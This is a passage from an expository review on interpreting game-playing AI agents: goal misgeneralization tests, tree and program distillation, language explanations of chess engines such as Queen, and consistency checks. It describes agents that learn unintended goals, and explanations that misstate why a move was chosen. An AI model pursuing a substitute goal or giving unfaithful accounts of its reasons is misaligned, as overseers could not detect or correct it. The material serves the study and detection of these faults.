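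Researchers learned more by changing the scene. Langosco and colleagues removed the coin, and Mini and colleagues moved the cheese. A developer could run both tests before releasing an agent, but only if they had already thought that the coin's position might matter. Even then, the results are partial. The coin test correctly showed that the critic ignored the coin, but it suggested that the goal was the wall when the policy was just heading right. The 11 cheese channels showed that the maze agent could locate cheese, but distances in the maze were the best predictor of when it would go there.

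Sokoban is the more encouraging case, because Taufeeque and colleagues predicted an unintended preference from the network's mechanism before testing for it. Such faults can be obvious in much simpler policies. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent whose policy is a small decision tree learned to cross one fixed grid with lava. It was clear from the tree that the agent had not learned the general goal, and this was checked by moving the goal and the lava.

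Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to automatically find the levels that reveal which goal an agent has learned. They first show why ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute, such as the corner. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α on average, so with α = 0.01, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with such an agent.

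Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the gap between its return and the best possible one. An agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese has the most regret on levels where the two are far apart, so nobody has to guess the substitute goal beforehand. They prove that an ideal version of this training limits the loss from a wrong goal, whatever mix of levels the agent meets later. The practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also needs access to levels that reveal the wrong goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

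Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's goals from its training history without looking inside the network. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some with a second shape as the goal in a later stage of training, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object, similar to a chess rating, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs held back from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the new goal shared no features with the first.

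Brown and Young used such data to build a model with a few variables that simulates how training changes an agent's preferences. The model also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, while the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line mostly followed the colour. A model fitted to one kind of agent and maze may therefore predict the wrong goal for another.

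## Replacing the network with rules a person can read

The lava agent's fault was easy to see because its whole policy was a small decision tree. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on the input, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each path through them ends in an action. The strongest game-playing agents are neural networks, but researchers can train a tree to copy one. They can also convert a network into a machine with a few memory states, or have a language model write a policy as a program.

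### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and fit a tree to its moves. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never reached, where the tree has no examples to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, therefore lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in the same states. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended this into VIPER, which also considers how much each decision matters:

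1. Let the network play some games, and record each state with the network's action as its label.
2. Draw a training set from the recorded states, picking states with larger weights more often, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the new tree play, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have chosen.
4. Add these states to the earlier ones and go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the best tree.

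For a network that always takes the action it values most, the weight of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the ball in Pong is about to pass just above the paddle, and the network's action values are 0.9 for up, 0.3 for staying and −0.7 for down. The label is "up" and the weight is the highest value minus the lowest, 0.9 − (−0.7) = 1.6. When the ball is flying away, the values might be 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The label is still "up", but the weight is only 0.02, so VIPER draws the first state 80 times as often. The weight is based on the worst action, which in the first state is moving down, but a tree that gets that state wrong might stay still instead.

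VIPER's tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes, counting both tests and actions, and won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. The tree received a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball and paddle, which are an easier input than the images the network played from. In a real system something has to extract these numbers from the screen, and if a network does it, that part of the agent is still opaque.

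### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the ball and paddle move in Atari Pong, so they could only check the tree's *robustness*, meaning how far its inputs can change before its action does. Robustness doesn't show whether the action is a good one. The check took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had produced no answer for the fifth after an hour. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the tools for trees and networks are too different for a fair comparison.

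Bastani and colleagues could prove more about a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball bouncing off the other three sides. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Both the tree and the ball's movements consist of linear pieces, so they could be written together as a set of linear inequalities. The researchers used a solver, Z3, to look for a starting point in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not return to that half within 40 steps. If there is none, the ball always comes back and the same argument applies from its new position, so the tree never loses.

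Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced this failure by hand to part of the tree and added one test at the top that chose a safer action. Z3 then found no further failures, which proves that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game, provided the ball's vertical speed doesn't fall below a set minimum.

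### Finite-state machines for agents with memory

VIPER's trees choose an action from the current state alone. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracts a *finite-state machine* from agents with a memory. The machine has a list of memory states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next memory state for every combination of memory state and observation.

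To build it, they trained two small networks to compress the agent's memory and its view of the screen into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1. They inserted these networks into the agent, so that everything it saw or remembered had to pass through the codes. Then they ran the agent, listed the codes that occurred, and merged those that had the same effect.

For Pong, this reduced 373 memory states to 3 and 372 observations to 10, and the machine still won every point. The latest observation always determined the action, so the agent didn't need its memory. The Bowling agent's machine, by contrast, had only one observation, which means it ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions ending in a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this is not obvious from watching it play.

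The machines are harder to read than one would expect from their size, because a network still converts each image into one of the ten observations, and Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the observations mean.

In Breakout, the agent scored 773, but the machines scored 377 to 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, a player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machines didn't press it and the game timed out. This moment is so rare that the compressing networks had not learned to encode it well.

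### How 99% agreement can lose every game

The usual measure of how well a copy matches the original is *fidelity*, the share of states in which both choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) gives the formula

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[copy(s) = original(s)]

where S is the set of test states and the bracket counts as 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. A missed button press in Breakout would hardly affect F, because it concerns a few states among thousands.

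Small disagreements also add up over a game. If a copy has a fidelity of 99% and makes 40 moves, the chance that it matches the original on all of them is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, assuming the disagreements are independent. About a third of its games would contain at least one move the original would not have played.

Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking two copies by fidelity can put the worse one first. In their example, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. If each end is 100 steps away and the reward is 300 points, a copy that always walks left misses the turn and gets nothing, though it agrees with the best policy in 99% of the states it visits. A copy that always walks right agrees in only 1%, but finds a reward of more than 299 points at the other end. VIPER is meant to prevent this kind of error by giving the most weight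 to states where a wrong action loses the most reward.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models rather than rely on simple copies to explain opaque ones. A copy that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If the copy matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user may not know which.

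A copy can also match the original's outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may not use race at all. Its scores could vary with race because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

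This objection applies only to separate copies. The account of the Sokoban agent's plans describes the network's own channels, and editing those channels changed the agent's moves. That account can still mislead because it is incomplete.

The simplified Pong game shows why it matters whether a tree explains the network or replaces it. The network didn't make the tree's mistake at the edge of the screen, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault it didn't have. The proof doesn't cover the network either, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether it has other faults. When the tree controls the paddle, the proof applies to the actual player, and the rules a person reads are the ones that choose the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 34 works on readable copies and 54 on policies meant to be understandable in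 themselves.

Replacing the network is attractive only if the readable model performs about as well. Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

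### Where trees keep up, and when they are too large

Games are a good test of Rudin's claim because the score measures how much performance is lost when a readable policy replaces a network. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simple copies of trained networks, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, the copies almost always matched the originals. Small trees could also solve Pong, though the pass mark was 14 points out of 21. No copy solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. Only about 400 of the copies were for Atari games, so a readable policy for Seaquest may still exist.

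*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees that have a maximum size of 1,024:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In Lunar Lander, the tree did better than the network it was copying, so it must have acted differently in ways that affected the result. This makes it a good replacement for the network but a doubtful explanation of it. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah scored much closer to its network, with 4,014 points against 4,189, but it was copying a weaker network and needed 9,757 nodes.

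Few people would call a tree of that size readable. Even the 769-node Pong tree contains 384 tests. If the tree is balanced, choosing a move takes about nine tests, which a patient person could follow, but predicting how it plays in general requires keeping track of all 384. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that people can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action but can't do a deep tree's computations themselves. Kohler and colleagues measure the time a policy takes to compute one action and the length of the whole policy written as code. By the second measure, a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Both measures are stand-ins for human understanding, since no people took part in the study.

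There is no agreed limit on how large a tree or program can be before people can't read it. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which is about scheduling rather than games, restricts its programs to a depth of 4 because people struggle with larger ones. A tree of that depth has at most 15 tests, the same number as the tree for simplified Pong. Even in the Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues found the fault with Z3 rather than by reading, though being able to read the tree helped them repair it. Some large trees could also be smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

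### Programs written by language models

A program can express some strategies more compactly than a tree because it can use loops, formulas and memory. Much of the earlier work used small special-purpose languages. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that a policy written in its language may be readable but inferior if the best strategy needs a loop. Language models can instead write policies in an ordinary language such as Python.

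Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors and for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Each new program had to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The best poker program estimates the probability p that the opponent will fold, and then values a raise roughly as

p · (pot) + (1 − p) · (expected result if the opponent calls)

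A reader can easily see from this how the program adapts. If an opponent always folds, p approaches 1 and the program bluffs with any hand, but if the opponent always calls, p approaches 0 and the program raises only with strong hands. The strongest version of the method averaged 49.3 points against three fixed opponents, compared with 13.3 for a method that trains neural networks.

The best rock-paper-scissors program is harder to follow. It combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each by the fifth power of its score, so doubling a predictor's score multiplies its weight by 32. Each predictor may be simple, but a reader would have to work through the match history to know what the program will play.

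In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that Python programs averaged a reward of 0.870 on 16 single-player text games. GPT-5.2-High, a language model that chose every move itself, averaged 0.844. The programs did better in only three games, worse in five and the same in eight, but they cost almost nothing to run. The comparison excludes networks trained for the games. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports that Python programs were competitive with such networks on Atari games.

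Programs have an advantage over networks in some cooperative games. Networks that train with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions, which fail with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Overcooked V2, where two players cook together. In one kitchen, networks scored 172 with their own copies but only 36 with networks from other training runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own copies and 191 with programs it had written independently.

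The programs did worse in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They scored at most 21.9 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with about 24.5 for the best networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints implies. They nearly closed the gap by training a network partly to imitate a program, but the resulting player is itself a network. They used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the programs, so a policy written as code isn't necessarily easy for people to understand.

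### Chess and Go

No one seems to have published a set of readable rules that is small enough for a person to follow and plays chess or Go nearly as well as the best networks. Lou and colleagues' method produced code that identified legal chess moves without error, but they tried writing complete policies only for single-player games because, they explain, two-player games often need a search during play.

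Readable rules can do much better when combined with a search. Stockfish gained 80 Elo points by adding a network to its hand-written evaluation function, which corresponds to an expected score of only about 61% against the old engine. But the old engine chose its moves by searching far more positions than a person could follow, so its policy was not readable even though its evaluation function was. Networks had a larger advantage in Go, where AlphaGo's policy network could usually beat the search program Pachi without searching.

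AI coding agents now write entire chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tests such engines against two opponents rated 1820 and 2150 and against weakened versions of Stockfish. It also warns that Elo ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable, so subtracting an engine's rating from Leela's rating on another list would not give the current gap in strength between them. That gap may narrow, since more capable language models generally wrote better programs in Chirra and colleagues' tests.

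Chess is a difficult case for Rudin's claim about accuracy, because a chess position consists entirely of meaningful features. One likely reason chess differs from predicting re-arrest is that re-arrest depends on many factors unavailable to any model, so extra complexity soon stops helping. In chess, every position has a definite result under perfect play, and more knowledge or calculation continues to help. If Rudin's proposed ban covered games, it would still allow a network to play chess, but it would not allow one to balance a pole, because a decision tree with three nodes does that perfectly.

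## Explaining a move in words

Without a readable policy that plays chess or Go at full strength, researchers can instead keep the engine and describe its choices in ordinary language. The search tree is the obvious place to start, because it records which moves the engine searched and the continuations it predicted for each.

### From a search tree to a paragraph

In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) describe a program that selects a few relevant moves and positions, then summarises the simulations below each one. If a user asks why it recommends a move, it shows the principal variation and the main alternatives at each step. If the user asks "why not" about another move, it shows the best line after that move and compares the outcomes of the two moves. In Connect Four, for instance, it can show which rows of four each player becomes more or less likely to complete. Someone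 has to choose such features by hand for each game.

The tree of moves has to be much smaller before a paragraph can explain it. In a chess puzzle where the solver makes three moves and the opponent always has 35 replies, a full plan needs a move for 1 + 35 + 35² = 1,261 positions. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, keep only the engine's best move for the solver and the opponent's three best replies, which leaves 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 positions, few enough for a paragraph to cover.

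This works best for tactics. A bad alternative often has a single refutation, which a reader can check on a board. But if a move is preferred because it does slightly better across thousands of quiet positions, no single line shows why. The evaluations at the ends of the lines also come from a network, which the tree doesn't explain. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* describes the same limit in Go. An engine's main line helps most when the player could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the line. More often, the engine's choice depends on its evaluation of the whole board.

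DecodeChess, a commercial service, turns Stockfish's analysis into text about threats, plans, concepts and the function of each piece. According to its *Watch a product tour*, users can compare the opponent's threats before and after the recommended move. Its *Answering Frequently Asked Questions* gives the usual search depth as about 24 and says that different parts of the site may recommend different moves because they search to different depths. Each explanation therefore describes one run of the engine. The algorithm that writes the text is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how closely the text follows the search.

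Even accurate numbers from a search tree can mislead. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built a program that explains moves in a large collection of board games by filling in text templates. In one game of Gomoku (five in a row), it chose a move with an estimated 54.9% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates and the best of them had 100%. The program attributed this to a second statistic that guided the search. But an estimate of 100% in a balanced position probably means that the search had tried the move only a few times. One of the listed alternatives had been tried 5 times, compared with 1,111 for the chosen move. The program also described 84 moves as very likely defeats, without giving the number of tries on which it based that description.

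*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model that answers questions from a recorded search tree. The test game is FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. Of 21 answers, 15 mentioned all the facts the researchers required. But checking whether an answer mentions risk can't catch a contradiction like the one in the example the paper prints. That answer first puts the risk of moving down at 34.1% and calls this a reason to reject the move, then puts it at 78.4% a few lines later. The chosen move had a risk of 58.4%, so by the first figure the agent rejected the safer move.

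### Whether a player can use the words

Cui and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether a description helps someone to play. A language model wrote a description of the pruned tree, and a player then tried to solve the puzzle with its help. At each turn, the opponent considered three replies and chose the one that the player handled worst. The score is the player's expected result in the final position, according to Stockfish. These are the averages when OpenAI's model o3 was both the writer and the player:

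| Help given to the player | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.622 |
| List of concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 |
| Tree described in words | 0.813 |
| Tree as structured data | 0.851 |
| Engine plays instead | 0.877 |

The verbal descriptions provided about five sixths of the benefit of the tree, and when o3 criticised and revised its own descriptions, they were as good as the tree. The list of concepts didn't help, presumably because it doesn't specify which move to make.

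Thirty students also solved puzzles from a chess book for children. Their average score rose from 0.437 without help to 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's. When the opponent always played the expected reply, the average was higher with o3's descriptions (0.604) than with the book's (0.573). Both gaps between o3 and the book are small compared with the spread between players, but they suggest that o3 explained the main line well and deviations from it less well.

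This test measures whether a reader can recover the engine's moves from the words, not whether the reasons are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction for descriptions of a language model's activations, where a sentence can contain enough information to reconstruct an internal state and still be false about it.

### Commentary guided by concepts

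Another source of words is the network itself. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, fitted linear classifiers for Stockfish's concepts to the last shared layer of a Leela network. For each move, they calculated how much every concept score changed and gave the concepts with the largest changes to the language model GPT-4o, along with an engine's evaluation. Five experienced players then rated comments on 50 moves:

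| | Correctness (0–1) | Completeness (0–1) | Illegal moves or missing pieces | Wrong verdict on the move or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments by people | 0.62 | 0.30 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 46% | 32% |
| With engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28% | 30% |
| With evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 20% | 34% |

The concepts made the comments more accurate overall but did not reduce wrong verdicts. The classifiers were 91% accurate on average, but the test was easy because Kim and colleagues used only positions with the top 5% and bottom 5% of scores for a concept.

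The moves came from games between people on an online forum, so Leela had not chosen them. The comments describe what a move changes, which may not be why the player chose it. For example, a capture always changes the material balance, even if the player made it to open a line towards the king.

### Queen

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces Queen, a model that chooses a move and explains it. Queen combines a Leela network of 240 million parameters, used as an encoder, with SmolLM3-3B, a general language model of 3 billion parameters. New layers between the two give the language model access to Leela's activations for all 64 squares as it generates each word. The language model's early layers receive input from Leela's early layers, and its later layers from Leela's later ones.

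The language model first has to learn what the activations mean. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both original networks and trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about where the pieces stand, and later ones were about which moves, captures and checks are possible. The hardest covered the same things for the position after up to eight further moves. Accuracy on new questions was between 96% and almost 100%.

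Next, Queen learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model. Seven rounds of further training followed, each with these steps:

1. The current version proposes three moves in a position and explains the position after each.
2. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, according to Stockfish, the procedure starts again from that later position.
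3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position.
4. If Stockfish prefers the merged explanation's main line to the one Queen first gave, the explanation becomes training material for the next version.

This imitates in words how a search computes the value of a position s from the positions after each move m:

V(s) = max over m of −V(position after m)

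The sign is negative because the opponent moves next. After enough rounds, Queen should be able to write directly what it previously had to work out from three separate analyses.

Queen's Elo rating rose from 1782 before the seven rounds to 2697 after them, with a dip from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth. Each rating comes from 32 games against engines. If every game were a win or a loss, the standard error would be about 80 points, so the dip could be chance, but the overall rise is too large to be. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that the paper rates the encoder alone at 2987. It also says that removing the encoder lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but this compares the finished Queen with a version without the encoder that was tested before the seven rounds. At that stage, Queen was rated 1782 with the encoder and 514 without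 it, a difference of 1,268 points. The version without the encoder lost every game, so its real strength could be lower than 514.

| | Queen | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2697 | 2071 | 2201 |
| Puzzles with a sound first move | 91.6% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Puzzles with no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| Structural coherence (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
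| Conceptual coherence (1–5) | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |

Queen's moves are clearly better than the analysis it gives for them. When its first move in a tactical puzzle was sound, the line it gave in support still contained a mistake 25% of the time, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. The rate was 21% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 19% for Gemini. Queen's rate may be higher partly because it finds the first move in harder puzzles.

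### Invented motifs

Structural coherence concerns the moves that an explanation discusses, and conceptual coherence concerns its chess ideas, such as whether a move it calls a fork really attacks two pieces. On the conceptual scale, a 3 means an explanation is generally right but has serious errors, and a 2 means most of its ideas are wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol graded all the explanations, including its own, and no human players took part. A bias toward its own text may have widened the gap, but Queen's low score is plausible because Stockfish checks the moves in every round of training, while nothing checks the ideas. If an explanation of a later position contains an invented motif, Qwen can copy it into the merged text, and the next version learns it.

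Bhaskar and colleagues' example explanation contains errors of this kind. It describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with "the bishop pair", which normally means having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, but White has both too. The recommended move, a quiet queen move to c2, doesn't depend on either claim.

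### Whose reasons does Queen give?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen simply copies Leela's preferred move and adds an explanation afterwards. They selected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen chose Leela's first choice in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They conclude that Queen doesn't simply reproduce Leela's policy.

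The figures rule out an exact copy, but an imperfect copy would also disagree often in these positions, because small errors can reorder nearly equal moves. Choosing at random among five moves would give only 20% agreement. It would help to know how often Queen agrees with Leela when one move is clearly best, or how often two Leela networks agree in the same 1,000 positions.

The disagreement also limits what the text can explain. In 53.8% of these positions, Queen justifies a move that Leela would not have chosen, so the text can't give Leela's reasons. At best it gives Queen's own reasons, and it may not do that either. In the printed example, the move comes before the discussion of the alternatives. A language model writes from left to right, so that discussion can't have influenced the choice, although Queen may have compared the alternatives internally first.

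Queen also learned from explanations in which a number decided the move and the words came afterwards, because Qwen had to recommend whichever move had the best numerical evaluation, even if the text about another move sounded more favourable. The type of text Queen started with seems to matter little for its strength. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's examples with ones based on templates and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, Queen reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the original.

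### Verbalization debt

Bhaskar and colleagues call the 290-point gap between Queen and its encoder a form of *verbalization debt*. They take the term from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for what a language model loses when it receives an engine's output as text instead of activations. That paper's system, LLAMIA, turns the activations of Leela's second-to-last layer into 32 extra inputs for a 14-billion-parameter language model. A second version has the same training but receives only text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values.

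| Task | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 45% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Commentary on whole games (score by a language model) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

When Harini and colleagues shuffled the 32 inputs, the scores fell towards those of the text-only version, so the gain depends on what the activations contain. Twelve skilled players also preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72.2% of 180 comparisons.

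Harini and colleagues conclude that an engine's knowledge can't be put into words faithfully. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because a short list of moves and numbers is a poor summary, and a fuller description might have narrowed the gap. The 290-point Elo difference between Queen and Leela measures something different. Queen reads Leela's activations directly, as LLAMIA does, so it has no debt in the original sense. It may play worse because its language model reads the activations imperfectly or because it has to learn to write and play at once. The Elo difference doesn't distinguish between these causes or show how much of Leela's knowledge reaches the text.

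In about 40% of the commentary episodes, LLAMIA's main strategy was to play a hypothetical move, consult Leela again and compare the two positions. This could make its commentary easier to trust, because readers can check a comment against the recorded consultations, at least where the comment depends on them.

### Testing whether the words report the cause

To find out whether an explanation names the real cause of a move, researchers have to change the cause. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple version for language models. It changes something in the prompt and compares whether this altered the decision with whether the explanation mentions it. For Queen, the change could be made inside the encoder while the board stays the same:

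1. Find a direction in Leela's activations that represents one concept, such as the opponent's threats.
2. Push the activations along it until Queen has written its move, and note whether the move changes.
3. Remove the push, and let Queen finish the explanation.
4. Compare how often the explanation gives threats as a reason when the push changed the move and when it didn't.

Removing the push matters because the language model uses the encoder's output to write both the move and the explanation. If the push stayed on, the explanation could change just because Queen now processed the board incorrectly, regardless of how it had chosen the move.

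The comparison in the last step also matters because it gives no credit for mentioning everything. Suppose one explainer mentions threats in 70% of the cases where threats changed the move and in 20% of the others, a difference of 50 points. A second explainer that mentions every concept every time scores 100% in both groups, so its difference is zero. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) shows that a test that uses only the first group gives a perfect score to an explanation that repeats the whole input.

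*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a cause that researchers have manipulated enters a language model's computation of an explanation, even if the explanation never names it. Its controls, which include a direction fitted to shuffled labels and a random direction of the same size, would also suit Queen.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a system that explains chess or Go moves. The closest work on games is *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which turns explanations of a Crafter agent into specific claims and proposes a change to the game to test each one. This can expose a false prediction about what the agent will do, but it changes the agent's input rather than a concept inside the network, so the agent could behave as predicted for a reason other than the one given. The first step toward such a test in chess is partly done, since Sandmann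 and colleagues found a direction for the opponent's threats in another Leela network and changed the network's moves by pushing its activations against that direction.

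## Whether inspection finds errors before opponents do

Explaining a blunder faithfully helps only after someone has noticed it. An attack that didn't use the program's weights exposed the most serious flaw yet found in a superhuman Go program. Simpler checks also need only an agent's outputs, and some don't need an opponent.

### Positions that should score alike

Nobody knows the exact worth of most chess positions, but some pairs of positions must be worth the same. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero on such pairs, with a search of 400 nodes per position. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, though the test can't tell which. They ran four checks:

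- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions of this kind.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions and turns, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Nor should playing the move that Leela itself considers best.

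The last three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of human games. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1:

| Check | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

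A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the points at stake in a game. The 0.03% in the second row is about 120 positions, but some of the errors are severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White checkmate.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela less consistent found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

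An agent can pass these checks and still be wrong if its errors are consistent. In the forgotten puzzle where Leela's network misses a mate on f1, it puts Black's chance of winning at 1.4% before the move and 0.3% after the retreat it prefers. These estimates are so close that the recommended-move check would not flag the error.

### Games with known answers

An exact solver catches consistent errors too, but only small games have one. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-type agents on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

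The Chomp solver gives each position s a Grundy number g(s), the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. The player to move is losing exactly when g(s) = 0, so the winning moves are those that leave the opponent a position with g = 0.

On a 2 × 2 board, the poisoned square alone has g = 0, and the poisoned square with one neighbour has g = 1. The position with both neighbours but no fourth square has g = 0, because every move from it leads to a position with g = 1. The first player therefore wins by taking the square diagonally opposite the poisoned one.

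Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of each agent with extra supervision. They added a term to the training error that pushes the policy towards the solver's best moves, and left the search unchanged. Each row of the table covers 60 games of self-play and a sample of positions reached by random moves:

| Game and training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in the games | Correct moves in random positions |
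|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 0 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver | 0 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, standard | 0 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, with solver | 34 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, standard | 0 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, with solver | 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

On both rectangular boards, the standard agent made a mistake on its first move in every game. Showing the network several recent positions instead of one didn't help. On square boards, the example games contained no mistakes, probably because there is a simple way to win. The first player leaves only the top row and the left column, then answers each move in one with the same move in the other.

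These rates don't carry over to chess. Winning in Chomp depends on a pattern that is hard to infer from games, and some of the Connect Four "mistakes" may only be slower wins, since that solver rates quicker wins higher. But in the example Connect Four game, the agent also gave away winning positions.

The last row matters most for inspection. That agent played 60 perfect games and still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Its games against itself didn't reveal those errors, but an opponent who led it into such positions could exploit them.

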